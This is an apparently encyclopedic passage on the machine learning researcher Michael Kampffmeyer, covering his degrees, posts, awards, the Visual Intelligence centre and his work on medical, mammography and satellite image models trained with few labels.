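# Michael Kampffmeyer: career and research at UiT and the Visual Intelligence centre

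## Education, academic posts and honours

Michael Kampffmeyer is a professor of machine learning at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, in Tromsø. He belongs to the UiT Machine Learning Group in the Department of Physics and Technology and takes part in Visual Intelligence, a research centre for deep learning on complex image data. He develops computer models that analyse images, many of which are medical scans or aerial and satellite images of the Earth. He works mostly on the models' need for many hand-labelled examples and the difficulty of explaining their outputs.

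### Basic concepts

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the word "dog", through layers of simple calculations. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It compares the network's output for each example with the correct answer, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times.

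A label is the correct answer attached to a training example, and a person usually has to supply it. Saying whether a photograph shows a dog takes little effort, but finding a tumour on a scan takes a lot of effort from a specialist. With too few labelled examples, a network tends to overfit, meaning it does well on the examples it trained on and badly on new ones.

Labelling is even more expensive for segmentation, which assigns every pixel of an image to a class, such as liver or background, so labelling one image means mapping all of it. In a summary of his doctorate for general readers, Kampffmeyer (2018) lists environmental monitoring, forestry and disaster monitoring as uses for segmenting aerial images.

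Before producing its output, a network represents each input as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Similar inputs should get similar embeddings, so if the numbers are treated as coordinates, similar inputs lie close together and a class can have a location. A prototype is a point in this space that represents a class or part of one, and the simplest way to get one is to average the embeddings of some examples. Suppose two image patches of liver have the embeddings (1, 4) and (3, 4), and two patches of spleen have (7, 1) and (9, 1). The prototypes are then (2, 4) for liver and (8, 1) for spleen. A new patch at (3, 3) is about 1.4 from the liver prototype and 5.4 from the spleen prototype, so the model classifies it as liver. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Prototypes matter in both parts of Kampffmeyer's research because an average needs few examples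 and a comparison with a prototype can be shown to a person.

### Two master's degrees

Kampffmeyer took two master's degrees at UiT, a year apart, and neither thesis was about image analysis. The first degree, in June 2014, was in Earth observation, within the Energy, Climate and Environment programme. *Numerical Modeling of Microwave Interactions with Sea Ice* (Kampffmeyer, 2014) dealt with a problem in physics. Radar instruments monitor sea ice by sending out microwaves and measuring how much the surface scatters back. The amount depends on the ice's roughness and composition, which makes the signal hard to interpret.

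His model calculated the scattering from a rough layer of ice on top of sea water. It combined electromagnetic wave theory with the finite element method, which divides a region into small pieces and finds an approximate solution over them. To make the ice realistic, Kampffmeyer used measurements of temperature, density and salinity from Van Keulenfjord on Svalbard to estimate how the ice's response to an electric field varies through the layer. He checked the model in cases where theory already gives an answer. For a flat surface, it agreed perfectly with the Fresnel equations, which describe how waves reflect at a boundary. It also reproduced the known scattering pattern of regularly repeating surfaces, and for slightly rough ones he found "clear similarities" with an established approximation. These checks compared the model only with theory, since the Svalbard measurements were inputs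 rather than radar readings that could test its output.

Kampffmeyer's second degree, in June 2015, was in computer science. The thesis, *Parallelization of the Alternating-Least-Squares Algorithm With Weighted Regularization for Efficient GPU Execution* (Kampffmeyer, 2015), deals with recommender systems, the software that suggests books on Amazon or films on Netflix. One common method starts from a table of users and items in which most ratings are missing. It gives each user and item a short list of numbers, chosen so that multiplying a user's list by an item's list approximates the known ratings. The same multiplication then predicts the missing ones. Finding both sets of lists at once is difficult, so alternating least squares, the algorithm in the thesis title, holds the items' lists fixed while it solves for the users', then does the reverse, and repeats.

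With one side fixed, each user's list is a separate small problem, so a graphics processor can solve many of them at the same time. Kampffmeyer's version ran up to 175.4 times faster than the same algorithm on an ordinary processor, though this somewhat overstates the method's advantage because the ordinary version did its calculations one after another. The results were closer against rival methods that also ran on graphics processors. His program outperformed a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network. Compared with stochastic gradient descent, which corrects the lists in many small steps, it did better on a dense table of ratings and slightly worse on a sparse one. He favoured his method partly for its convenience, since it has fewer settings to choose than gradient descent.

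### The doctorate

He stayed at UiT for a three-year doctorate under Robert Jenssen, who then led the Machine Learning Group and now directs Visual Intelligence. Arnt-Børre Salberg was co-supervisor. The Research Council of Norway funded the work through a grant for a project on "the Next Generation Learning Machines". In 2016 Kampffmeyer attended a deep learning summer school that Aaron Courville and Yoshua Bengio organised. His dissertation is dated August 2018, and he received the degree that October.

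Kampffmeyer (2018), in *Advancing Segmentation and Unsupervised Learning Within the Field of Deep Learning*, began from two complaints about the field. One was that researchers had mostly developed deep learning on photographs from hand-held cameras, in which the object of interest is large and the data are ordinary colours. He compared a typical photograph of 500 by 342 pixels with an aerial image of 6,000 by 6,000, which has about 210 times as many pixels. The important objects in an aerial image may be tiny, and the data may include infrared and height measurements as well as colours. He noted that methods that ignored these differences had done poorly on classes that cover only a few pixels.

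His other complaint was that most of the advances had come from supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled, while learning from unlabelled data was, in his words, "still in its infancy". He gave the example of medicine, where collecting and labelling images is very expensive. Borrowing another hospital's images doesn't easily solve the problem, because they can differ in noise, contrast and resolution.

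The thesis contains seven papers, and he is first author of six. Four are about segmentation:

- two on classifying land cover in cities from aerial images, both with Salberg and Jenssen;
- one on chest images, which estimates the size of the heart relative to the chest, a sign of heart enlargement;
- one on salient segmentation, which means picking out the part of a picture that attracts attention.

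The chest paper also belongs to the unsupervised half, because its aim is a model that trains on one hospital's data and works at another without new labels. The other three papers in that half cover clustering (finding groups in unlabelled data), learning compact representations, and zero-shot learning, in which a model has to recognise classes it has seen no images of.

Some of this work is "unsupervised" only in a loose sense. A zero-shot model learns from labelled images, though not of the classes it is tested on, and the chest model needs labels from the first hospital. In all four papers, labels are missing where a standard method would require them. The paper on salient segmentation fits the plan less well because it is not tied to aerial or medical images. Kampffmeyer justified it by saying that the technique has many uses as a first step in other tasks, including tasks in both of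 those fields, and that existing models had become much more complicated for small gains.

He also expected that neural networks could learn better from unlabelled data by using some ideas from older branches of machine learning, in particular kernel methods (which work from measures of similarity between data points) and information theoretic learning. These had been successful on such data before deep learning became dominant, and the papers on clustering and representations are attempts to apply their ideas to neural networks. Three of the seven papers, on salient segmentation, clustering and zero-shot learning, were still under review when he submitted the thesis.

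### Carnegie Mellon and Berlin

From September 2017 to July 2018 Kampffmeyer was a visiting scholar at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, in the laboratory of Eric Xing, a professor in the Machine Learning Department. Xiaodan Liang, a researcher there, mentored him. Kampffmeyer worked on salient segmentation, zero-shot learning and video summarisation, which reduces a long recording to its important parts. Three of the seven papers in his dissertation came out of the visit. Xing and Liang co-wrote these papers, which cover chest images, salient segmentation and zero-shot learning.

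Liang was still publishing with Kampffmeyer in 2025 and 2026, on generating human movement in three-dimensional scenes and on software that shows how clothes would look on a person. Yujia Zhang, another co-author from the Pittsburgh period, was also still publishing with him, on searching through video. These collaborations explain why some titles in his publication list have little to do with hospitals or satellites and look out of place beside the rest.

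Kampffmeyer's second stay came a year after his doctorate, when he visited Klaus-Robert Müller's laboratory at the Technical University of Berlin from September to December 2019. Müller worked there within the Berlin Center for Machine Learning.

### Posts at UiT and NR

Kampffmeyer trained at UiT and made his career there. He was an associate professor before becoming a professor at 32, according to *Michael ble professor som 32-åring* (2025), an interview in the regional newspaper Nordlys. Khrono gave his age as 33 on 5 June 2024 in *Michael (33) vant prestisjetung pris* (2024), so he must have been promoted between June 2022 and June 2024.

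He also holds a part-time post at the Norwegian Computing Center (NR), a research institute in Oslo. NR lists him as Professor II, the Norwegian title for a part-time professorship held alongside a main job elsewhere. He previously held a lower grade there. NR's entry for *UiT-gruppe får millionstøtte for å tolke bilder*, a 2021 iTromsø interview about his 2020 research grant, has listed him as "Senior Research Scientist II". NVA, the national register of Norwegian research, lists two former senior researcher posts for him in different units of NR, and his present professorship is in one of those units.

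In the acknowledgements of his thesis, Kampffmeyer recalled watching the Machine Learning Group grow from four colleagues to more people than he had space to mention. Jenssen no longer leads the group. Kristoffer Wickstrøm, an associate professor who also works on explanation and on learning from few labels, describes himself as its leader on his UiT staff page. He and Kampffmeyer often publish together.

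Kampffmeyer seems to have shifted from writing papers to supervising them, judging by the order of names. He was first author of six of the seven papers in his thesis. The 50 most recent items on UiT's staff page *Michael Kampffmeyer* run into the autumn of 2026, and his name comes first on one, a piece in the magazine *EU Research*. The first author of the others is often a doctoral student, and his name tends to be near the end, where machine learning papers usually list senior authors. The items include two doctoral theses from November 2025, one on Arctic vegetation as seen by satellite and radar and one on the automatic inspection of power lines. Both list him after the candidate, presumably as supervisor.

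In 2026, NR's staff page *Michael C Kampffmeyer* listed 130 publications, but the list mixes research papers with conference talks, and NR's publication database also includes newspaper interviews. A project can appear more than once. A 2026 study of breast cancer risk, for example, is listed both as a conference presentation and as the published paper. A better measure of his output is the number of papers that pass review at the large conferences, which count for as much in machine learning as journals do in other sciences. In 2025 he announced ten such acceptances. Three were at MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing, and the rest were at general conferences on machine learning, artificial intelligence and computer vision.

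### Awards and keynotes

In June 2024 Kampffmeyer received the Early Career Investigator Award of NORA, the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium. Khrono called it a "prestigious prize" in its headline. A committee chooses the winners of NORA's awards. It chose the statistician Arnoldo Frigessi for the lifetime achievement award, citing his publications, leadership of research centres and supervision of more than 40 doctoral students, according to BigInsight's *Arnoldo Frigessi awarded NORA's Lifetime achievement Award*.

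UiT gave Kampffmeyer its Young Researcher Award at its annual celebration in April 2025. UiT wrote in its *News archive* that he was among its youngest professors and had already distinguished himself through his contributions to AI research. Nordlys interviewed him later that month, and UiT wrote in its summary of the article that he was winning recognition for work on more efficient AI models.

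He has also given keynote lectures at the 27th Conference on Medical Image Understanding and Analysis (MIUA) in July 2023 and at a workshop of the MICCAI conference in October 2024. The workshop was on the interpretability of machine intelligence in medical image computing, meaning whether people can understand how a model analyses a scan.

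## Work with the Visual Intelligence centre and its partners

### The centre

Visual Intelligence is a Centre for Research-based Innovation (SFI in Norwegian), where researchers work on problems brought by companies and public bodies, and all sides contribute to the cost. The Research Council of Norway and a group of private and public partners fund it for eight years, according to director Robert Jenssen's staff page at UiT. UiT hosts the centre, and the other two research partners are NR and the University of Oslo. According to NR's *Visual Intelligence*, UiT's rector, Anne Husebekk, opened the centre on 14 January 2021, and it will close in 2028.

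The centre spent 22.8 million kroner in its first year, according to Visual Intelligence's *Annual Report 2021*. The Research Council covered a little over a third of this. Public partners contributed 6.5 million, UiT 3.7 million and companies 2.9 million. Of the four application areas, medicine and health cost the most, at 8.4 million, followed by marine sciences at 6.0 million. Earth observation and energy cost less than 3 million each.

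The partners take part for different reasons. GE Vingmed Ultrasound makes heart scanners and wants them to take measurements automatically. The Institute of Marine Research counts fish and seals, and its estimates are used in setting fishing quotas. The oil company Equinor needs to interpret seismic images of the rock under the seabed, while Kongsberg Satellite Services looks for ships and oil spills from space. The University Hospital of North Norway and the Cancer Registry of Norway are also partners. The list has changed slightly since 2021, when the aerial survey company Terratec was a partner. NR's current list includes the oil company Aker BP but not Terratec.

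The centre divides its research into four challenges that come up in all these areas: learning from limited data, using context, estimating how certain a prediction is, and making predictions that people can understand and rely on. For example, a model that detects oil on the sea can use the wind speed as context.

### Kampffmeyer's role

In 2021 Kampffmeyer led the centre's research on learning from limited data as principal investigator, with Anne Solberg of the University of Oslo and Line Eikvil of NR as co-investigators. The centre concentrated on this challenge in its early years because most partners had described it as an immediate need. The annual report also lists explainability, medicine and marine science among his main research areas.

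A workshop with the partners showed that they often had plenty of images but few usable labels. Existing labels were incomplete or inconsistent, and usually meant for another purpose. The common remedy is to take a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and adjust it to the new task. Visual Intelligence considered this infeasible for its partners because their images differ too much from photographs. Kampffmeyer's team therefore planned work on unlabelled images, on learning new classes from a few examples, and on weak labels, such as a radiology report that gives the number of tumours in a scan but not their locations. The first published result was a method for recognising fish in sonar images.

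He also chaired UiT's new five-year master's programme in AI, which took its first students in autumn 2021. The centre's researchers teach many of the programme's compulsory courses.

Positron emission tomography (PET) shows how the body takes up a radioactive tracer, but the most precise measurements require blood samples from an artery during the scan. In November 2021 Kampffmeyer, Jenssen, Wickstrøm and four others submitted a disclosure of invention for a model that predicts the blood measurements from the PET images. In March 2026 Kampffmeyer and several of the same people published such a model for small animals.

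### The MedEx grant

In December 2020, a month before the centre opened, Kampffmeyer won a grant from FRIPRO, the Research Council's open competition for researchers' own ideas. The UiT Machine Learning Group announced it in *Publicity* as a project on explainable image analysis that he would head, and expected it to benefit the centre as well. The project is almost certainly MedEx ("Next generation explainable medical computer vision"), which the centre's annual report lists as an associated project with a grant from FRINATEK, the part of FRIPRO for natural science and technology. A UiT headline from January 2021 put Kampffmeyer's grant at 12 million kroner, about half of what the whole centre spent in 2021, although MedEx has lasted several years.

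The project asked why hospitals rarely use deep learning even though it does well in research. The Research Council of Norway gives three reasons in its project entry: the models don't produce explanations for their results, nobody understands well enough how they learn, and there are too few labelled patients. MedEx was to develop models that produce explanations for their decisions, learn from unlabelled images and work at more than one hospital. The main application was finding lung cancer on PET, MR and CT scans, and the second was detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, in images of the eye. The Council describes the project as "a high-risk endeavor".

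Kampffmeyer explained MedEx to a wider audience in the magazine EU Research (2025), which described the aim as detecting disease earlier than is possible today. By then, the applications seem to have shifted from lung cancer and diabetic retinopathy, the two diseases whose diagnosis the project set out to improve. None of the 50 most recent items on UiT's list of his work has either disease in its title, while many are about the breast, the heart or the liver. The shift may matter little for the methods, which the Research Council's entry describes as generic, but it means that the project's results are easier to find in papers on method than in work on those two diseases.

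### Who does what

Kampffmeyer works with several groups of collaborators, depending largely on the kind of image. Jenssen and Wickstrøm are his main partners at UiT for medical images and general methods. Jenssen's background is in the information theory and kernel methods that Kampffmeyer drew on in his thesis. Wickstrøm, a doctoral student in 2021, is now a principal investigator at the centre. All three co-authored a January 2026 paper on segmenting the liver, its blood vessels and its tumours using partly labelled training scans.

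Salberg, the NR researcher who co-supervised Kampffmeyer's doctorate, is his main collaborator on satellite images and led the centre's marine research in 2021. The two later co-supervised Qinghui Liu's doctorate, with Jenssen as main supervisor. In December 2021, Liu defended a thesis on mapping land cover. Salberg and Kampffmeyer also published a method with Muhammad Sarmad in 2025 for sharpening images from the European satellite Sentinel-2.

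Kampffmeyer's work with Liang has little to do with the centre's application areas. In September 2026, they and seven others published MMTryon, a system that takes pictures of several garments and a written instruction, such as to leave a jacket unzipped, and generates a picture of a person wearing them. Earlier systems relied on a separate segmentation model to find the clothes to replace, and its mistakes showed in the result. MMTryon trains without explicit segmentation, so even this work is partly aimed at reducing the need to mark images.

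Doctoral students often link the centre to a particular partner. Durgesh Singh, for example, works on heart ultrasound. Erik Steen, chief engineer at GE Vingmed Ultrasound, wrote in the 2021 annual report that the company would begin with automatic distance measurements that work on a wider range of patients. In 2025 Singh, Kampffmeyer and others published a method for measuring the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. That November, Singh, Kampffmeyer and Steen appeared in an article on UiT's website about detecting heart disease faster. Stine Hansen, who was a doctoral student at UiT in 2021 working on medical image segmentation with few labels, now works at the University Hospital of North Norway's centre for clinical AI. She also co-wrote the studies on breast cancer.

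### Predicting breast cancer from several years of mammograms

About 250,000 women take part in Norway's breast screening programme each year. The Cancer Registry, which is responsible for the programme, expects demand to grow. Kampffmeyer and his colleagues are developing models that estimate a woman's risk of getting breast cancer in the years after a mammogram. A screening programme could use these estimates to invite women at high risk more often and others less often.

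Older breast cancer risk models such as Tyrer–Cuzick rely mainly on clinical information collected by hand. Mirai, a neural network from 2021, uses mammograms and predicts long-term risk much better. But it uses only one examination, whereas a radiologist would compare the new images with earlier ones, because a change in the tissue can be a warning sign.

The comparison is hard for a computer because the breast is soft, and its position and shape under the machine vary slightly each time. Suppose a harmless spot lies 300 pixels from the edge of the image in 2022 and 330 pixels from it in 2024. A model that compares the two images pixel by pixel will register this as one spot disappearing and a new one appearing. The images need to be aligned so that each position shows the same tissue in both years.

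An old mammogram can be aligned with a new one in three ways. Image alignment warps the old mammogram to fit the new one before either goes into the risk model. Feature alignment first turns both mammograms into grids of embeddings, then warps one grid to fit the other. Implicit alignment uses no warping, so the network has to learn which parts correspond.

Solveig Thrun of UiT worked with Hansen, Kampffmeyer and others on a paper comparing image and feature alignment, presented at MICCAI in 2025. *The Impact of Longitudinal Mammogram Alignment on Breast Cancer Risk Assessment* (Thrun, Hansen and colleagues, 2025), a longer study with co-authors from Bologna, Lübeck and the Netherlands Cancer Institute, followed in November. For a conference in Tromsø in January 2026, Thrun's team summarised a comparison of all three approaches on two large sets of mammograms. According to the abstract on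 NR's website, aligning the images gave the most accurate predictions and warped the breast in anatomically plausible ways. Plausibility matters because an unconstrained warp could shrink a growing tumour back to its old size. One likely reason for the higher accuracy is that embedding grids are coarser than images, so small shifts are harder to correct in them. The most accurate method was the team's own, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the comparison.

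The next model, LMV-Net, added a second view. A screening examination normally includes an image of each breast from above (CC) and one at an angle from the side (MLO), and tissue that hides a tumour in one may not hide it in the other. LMV-Net combines the two views and aligns images from different years, while earlier models did only one or the other. Thrun and seven colleagues presented it at MICCAI in September 2026, in *Longitudinal Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction*. The model predicted risk better than existing models on two public datasets, EMBED from the United States and CSAW-CC from Sweden. The improvement held across levels of breast density, which is important because dense tissue makes tumours harder to see. Neither dataset is Norwegian, so the model still needs to be tested on women in the Cancer Registry's screening programme.

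LMV-Net was also limited in practice, because models that align earlier examinations typically require a fixed number of them. A woman at her first screening has none, and others have missed a round. *Explicitly Aligned Multi-View Breast Cancer Risk Prediction from Variable-Length Screening Histories* (October 2026) extends the approach to histories of different lengths.

Risk models are hard to compare because research groups prepare the images and calculate the scores in different ways. Thrun and the same colleagues therefore built BCRBench, a free software package that runs five models through the same preparation, training and testing on EMBED and CSAW-CC. The models are Mirai, OA-BreaCR, VMRA-MaR, ImgFeatAlign and LMV-Net. One of the package's two measures, the C-index, is the share of pairs of women in which the model gave the higher risk to the one who got cancer sooner. Guessing scores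 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In this common test, the models that used several examinations did better than those that used one. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between separately published scores, since differences in preparation can't explain the result. But the benchmark's developers also tested their own models on it. They created LMV-Net, and Thrun and Kampffmeyer developed VMRA-MaR with Zijun Sun of the University of Bologna. The code is public, so other groups can check the results and add their own models.

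Dynamo (2026), by Sun, Enze Ge, Thrun and Kampffmeyer, accounts for the time between screenings. Women don't come to screening at even intervals, and a change over one year means something different from the same change over four. Dynamo treats a woman's history as a continuous path, using a neural controlled differential equation. In simple form, the equation is dz = f(z) dX, where X is the path through the examinations, z is the model's running summary of the patient, and f is a neural network that determines how much the summary changes when X does. The summary therefore has a value at every moment, including between visits.

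Dynamo also learns from radiologists' written reports. During training, the program hides words in a report, and the model fills them in using the images, a question and the timing of the examinations. This works around the shortage of labels because hospitals already have the reports, and the hidden words serve as the correct answers.

The gains on EMBED were moderate. For risk prediction, Dynamo reduced the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, by 11.81% compared with earlier models. For a woman given a 10% risk, the squared difference is 0.01 if she stays healthy and 0.81 if she gets cancer, so a lower score is better. Dynamo also improved agreement on BI-RADS, the scale on which radiologists grade how suspicious a mammogram looks, by 3.59%. Both figures are relative, so a Brier score of 0.100 would fall to about 0.088. The C-index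 measures only how well a model ranks women by risk, while the Brier score also reflects whether the percentages are right. A screening programme that sets its intervals by a risk threshold would need both.

### THOR and satellite images

Kampffmeyer's main project with NR on satellite images is FM4CS, or "Foundation Models for Climate and Society". A foundation model is a large network trained once on many unlabelled or loosely labelled examples, which users then adapt to their own tasks with far fewer labels. This offers an alternative to ImageNet for images that look nothing like photographs. The project's model is THOR. The paper *THOR* (2026) has seven authors, with Theodor Forgaard first, Kampffmeyer second to last and Salberg last.

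THOR combines data from three families of European satellites. Sentinel-1 carries radar, which works through clouds and in the dark. Sentinel-2 records visible and infrared light, with details down to 10 metres. Sentinel-3 has one instrument that measures colour in 21 bands and another that also measures heat, with pixels up to a kilometre wide. THOR was the first model to handle data from all three together at their original resolutions. These data are very different from the photographs that dominated the field when Kampffmeyer wrote his thesis.

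Its other new feature concerns the amount of computation it needs. Models of this type cut an image into square patches and compute an embedding for each. Smaller patches preserve more detail but increase the number of patches. An image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 64 patches if each is 32 pixels wide, and 4,096 if each is 4 pixels wide. Each layer also compares every patch with every other, so that step takes about 4,000 times as much computation with the smaller patches. Most models work only with the patch size they were trained on, so their developers have to choose the balance between detail and computation in advance for all users.

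THOR was instead trained on images of randomly varying size, with patches that varied at random between 4 and 32 pixels, so the same weights work with different patch sizes. Somebody mapping sea ice over a whole ocean could choose large patches for a quick, coarse result, and somebody looking for small buildings could choose small ones, which take more computation but show finer detail. Neither would have to retrain the model. THOR comes in four sizes, from 7.6 million to 314 million weights, and the smallest can run on modest equipment.

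THOR achieved state-of-the-art results on PANGAEA, a collection of tasks for comparing models of this kind, which includes a version with only 10% of the training labels. Its advantage was clearest when labels were scarce. The 10% version is more relevant to the centre's partners, since few of them could label enough images to train a model from scratch.

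## Learning from few labelled images

### The argument

Kampffmeyer's papers give several reasons for training models with fewer labels. The most obvious is that a specialist's time is expensive. In *Anomaly Detection-Inspired Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation Through Self-Supervision With Supervoxels*, Hansen, Gautam and colleagues (2022), with Kampffmeyer as last author, point out that doctors could want a computer to outline a huge number of different structures. An ordinary segmentation network finds only the classes it trained on, so every new structure requires new labels and more training.

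Labels can also be unreliable. In *Semi-supervised target classification in multi-frequency echosounder data* (2021), Choi, Kampffmeyer and colleagues describe how an operator marks fish on sonar images by adjusting a detection threshold until the edges of a school look right, then judging the species from how strongly the school reflects each sound frequency. Some of this skill is tacit, so another operator might draw different outlines, and checking the labels with a trawl is very expensive.

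Unlabelled images are much easier to get than labelled ones, and they have structure that a model can use. Neighbouring pixels that look alike usually belong to the same organ, and a class without any images often resembles a class that has many. In his thesis, Kampffmeyer wrote of a "large untapped potential" in unlabelled data. If a model has already learned this structure, an expert might need to provide only one or two examples. However, the groups a computer finds in unlabelled data may not be the ones the expert cares about.

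### Early work

In *Semantic Segmentation of Small Objects and Modeling of Uncertainty*, Kampffmeyer, Salberg and Jenssen (2016) trained on 11 labelled aerial images of Vaihingen, a small town in Germany, and tested on 5. Cars were the difficult class because they cover few pixels. Standard training adds up the error over all pixels, so a network can do well overall while missing most of the cars. The researchers therefore multiplied each class's error by the median class frequency divided by that class's own frequency. If the median class covers 20% of the pixels and cars cover 1%, a mistake on a car pixel counts 20 times as much as one on the median class.

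This raised the F1 score for cars from 43.0% to 92.6%. The F1 score combines the share of car pixels found with the share of "car" predictions that are right. Overall accuracy hardly changed, going from 86.7% to 86.5%. The abstract reports a lower result, 80.6% for cars, which still beat earlier methods on these images.

They also measured the network's uncertainty by running it ten times with random parts switched off and recording how much the output varied. The network was more accurate on pixels where its output varied little. An operator could therefore check only the uncertain areas, which would also save expert time.

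The other thesis papers deal with different kinds of missing information. For land cover, Kampffmeyer trained a network to imitate the features of a sensor that might be unavailable later. The chest paper uses one network to outline the organs and another to distinguish these outlines from hand-drawn ones. Outlines should look similar at every hospital even if the images don't, so the second network can correct the first on unlabelled images. The method for salient segmentation predicts whether each pixel is connected to its neighbours. The network in the work on compact representations compresses its inputs while keeping similar inputs similar.

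The clustering paper shows most clearly how he brought older theory into neural networks. It uses the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence between two clusters:

D = −log [ ∫pq / √(∫p² ∫q²) ]

p and q describe how densely each cluster fills the embedding space. If the clusters coincide, the fraction is 1 and D is 0. If they are compact and far apart, the fraction is close to 0 and D is large. Training the network to increase D therefore produces compact, separate clusters without any labels.

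### Classes without images

*Rethinking Knowledge Graph Propagation for Zero-Shot Learning* (Kampffmeyer, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which came out of Kampffmeyer's stay at Carnegie Mellon, uses a graph of related classes to make up for the missing images.

The method starts with a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes. The network turns an image into 2,048 numbers, and its last layer holds a list of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies each of the image's numbers by the matching weight and adds up the results. It predicts the class with the highest score. Adding a new class therefore only requires a new list of weights.

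A second network predicts these weights. Its input is the ImageNet hierarchy, which links each class to broader and narrower classes, and a word embedding of each class's name. It learns to reproduce the known weights of the 1,000 classes and produces weights for all the others at the same time. An okapi, for example, is close to a giraffe in the hierarchy, so its predicted weights should be similar to the giraffe's. *Zero-shot and Few-shot Learning with Knowledge Graphs* (2021), a survey, describes related methods for recognising actions in videos and ingredients in pictures of food.

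Each layer of such a graph network mixes a class's numbers with those of its neighbours. It takes several layers to bring in information from distant relatives, but the repeated mixing also makes the classes more alike. Kampffmeyer and his co-authors instead used a shallow network and linked each class directly to all its ancestors and descendants, giving distant ones smaller weights.

On about 1,500 new classes closely related to the known ones, the method picked the right class for 26.6% of images, compared with 19.8% for the best earlier method. On all of the nearly 21,000 new classes it got 3.0%, up from 1.8%, which is hundreds of times better than guessing but far from useful. The direct links contributed little, since a shallow network without them reached 26.2% on the closely related classes. When the 1,000 known classes were also possible answers, accuracy on the closely related classes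 fell to 10.3%, because the model tended to assign images to a similar known class.

### ADNet

Few-shot segmentation is more realistic for a hospital, since a doctor can usually outline an organ once. The usual method makes prototypes for the organ and for the background, then assigns each pixel to the nearest one. But in an abdominal scan, the background to the liver is everything else, including the kidneys, spleen, spine and fat, and a few labelled slices can't show all of it. ALPNet, the leading earlier method, used about 246 background prototypes on average.

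ADNet, the method that Hansen and colleagues developed, uses none. It has one prototype, for the organ, and treats everything unlike it as an anomaly. The prototype p is the average embedding of the pixels inside the doctor's outline. Each pixel x in a new scan then gets an anomaly score:

S = −20 × cos(x, p)

The cosine is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so S runs from −20 for a perfect match to 20. ADNet compares the score with a threshold T, which it learns during training, to get the probability that the pixel belongs to the organ:

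P(organ) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.5(S − T)))

Suppose the prototype is (3, 4) and T is −17. A pixel with the embedding (4, 4) has a cosine of 0.99 and a score of −19.8, so its probability is about 80%. A pixel at (5, 0) has a cosine of 0.6 and a score of −12, which gives about 8%. ADNet can assign this low probability without identifying the second pixel as spleen, bone or anything else.

Training needs no labelled scans. An algorithm first divides each scan into supervoxels, which are three-dimensional blocks of similar neighbouring points. ADNet picks a supervoxel at random and treats it as an organ. One slice through it serves as the labelled example, and ADNet has to find the same supervoxel in another slice after one of the two slices is randomly distorted. An extra term in the training objective lowers T, which pushes the embeddings of an organ closer together.

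The researchers also made the test harder. In earlier tests, somebody had to mark which slices of the new scan contained the organ, which a doctor would have to do for every patient. ADNet had to segment the whole scan using one labelled slice from another patient. The researchers measured accuracy with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size, so 100% is a perfect match. On 20 abdominal MRI scans, ADNet averaged 72.4% and ALPNet 52.1%. On 35 heart scans, where the background varies less, ADNet averaged 69.6% and ALPNet 67.7%.

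Further tests by Hansen and colleagues suggest that supervoxels contributed more to the large gain on the abdomen than ADNet's way of handling the background, to which they mainly attribute it. ALPNet had trained on superpixels, the two-dimensional equivalent, and its score rose to 68.1% when it trained on supervoxels. ADNet scored only 54.0% with superpixels. With the same training, ADNet was ahead by about 2 to 4 points.

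ADNet can confuse the left kidney with the spleen because the boundary between them is faint in some scans. The algorithm can then put both organs in the same supervoxel, and ADNet learns to give them similar embeddings. It scored 62.3% on the left kidney and 86.5% on the right.

### The Tied Prototype Model

*Tied Prototype Model for Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (Kim, Hansen and Kampffmeyer, 2025) aims to fix three limitations of ADNet. ADNet uses a single prototype, which describes an organ poorly when its parts look different. It also handles only one organ at a time, and it uses the same threshold for every patient and organ, although a liver fills much more of a slice than a kidney does.

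Their model, TPM, describes the organ and the background as two bell-shaped distributions with the same centre, narrow for the organ and wide for the background. Sharing a centre makes the boundary a closed circle around the prototype, so everything far away counts as background. If the centres were separate, the boundary would be a straight line between them, and a strange pixel far out on the organ's side would count as organ.

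In a one-dimensional example where the organ has a spread of 1, the background has a spread of 3, and both are equally common, a pixel exactly at the prototype has a 75% probability of being organ. The probability falls to 50% at a distance of about 1.6 and to 5% at a distance of 3. Kim and her co-authors proved that TPM with one prototype is equivalent to ADNet if all embeddings have length 1. ADNet is therefore a special case of TPM, whose formula also works with several prototypes or several organs.

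They base the threshold on the observation that the Dice score is close to its best when the model marks the correct number of pixels as organ. In training, where the correct number is known, they sort the pixels by distance from the prototype and set the threshold just after that number of pixels. For a new scan, they estimate the number from the organ's size in the labelled example and the position of the slice.

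The table gives Kim and colleagues' average Dice scores for the same four abdominal organs on MRI and CT scans, with one organ segmented at a time.

| Method | MRI | CT |
|---|---|---|
| ADNet | 69.5% | 44.4% |
| TPM, one prototype, estimated threshold | 75.0% | 50.9% |
| TPM, five prototypes, estimated threshold | 75.2% | 52.7% |
| TPM, one prototype, threshold from the true organ size | 85.9% | 72.5% |
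| TPM, five prototypes, threshold from the true organ size | 85.4% | 72.3% |

Most of the improvement comes from the threshold. Four extra prototypes add 0.2 points on MRI and 1.8 on CT, but make the results slightly worse when the true organ size is known. The methods in the last two rows can't be used in practice because they require the true organ size, but their results show that better estimates of organ size would help far more than better prototypes.

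The gains were larger when the model handled several organs at once. Kim and her co-authors compared TPM with ADNet++, an extension of ADNet that handles several organs only after training. TPM, which was trained on five classes at a time, raised the average from 55.0% to 66.7% on MRI and from 30.6% to 40.3% on CT. The CT score is still so low that a doctor would have to redraw many of the outlines.

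### Fish on sonar

The sonar studies use data from the Institute of Marine Research's survey of sandeel in the North Sea, which takes place every April and May. Sandeel is a small, fatty fish that seabirds and larger fish depend on, and many seabirds failed to breed in 2004 after its numbers fell sharply. Choi and colleagues trained a network on recordings from 2011 to 2017 at four sound frequencies and tested it on recordings from 2018 and 2019. They cut the recordings into small square patches, and the network classified each as sandeel, other fish or background.

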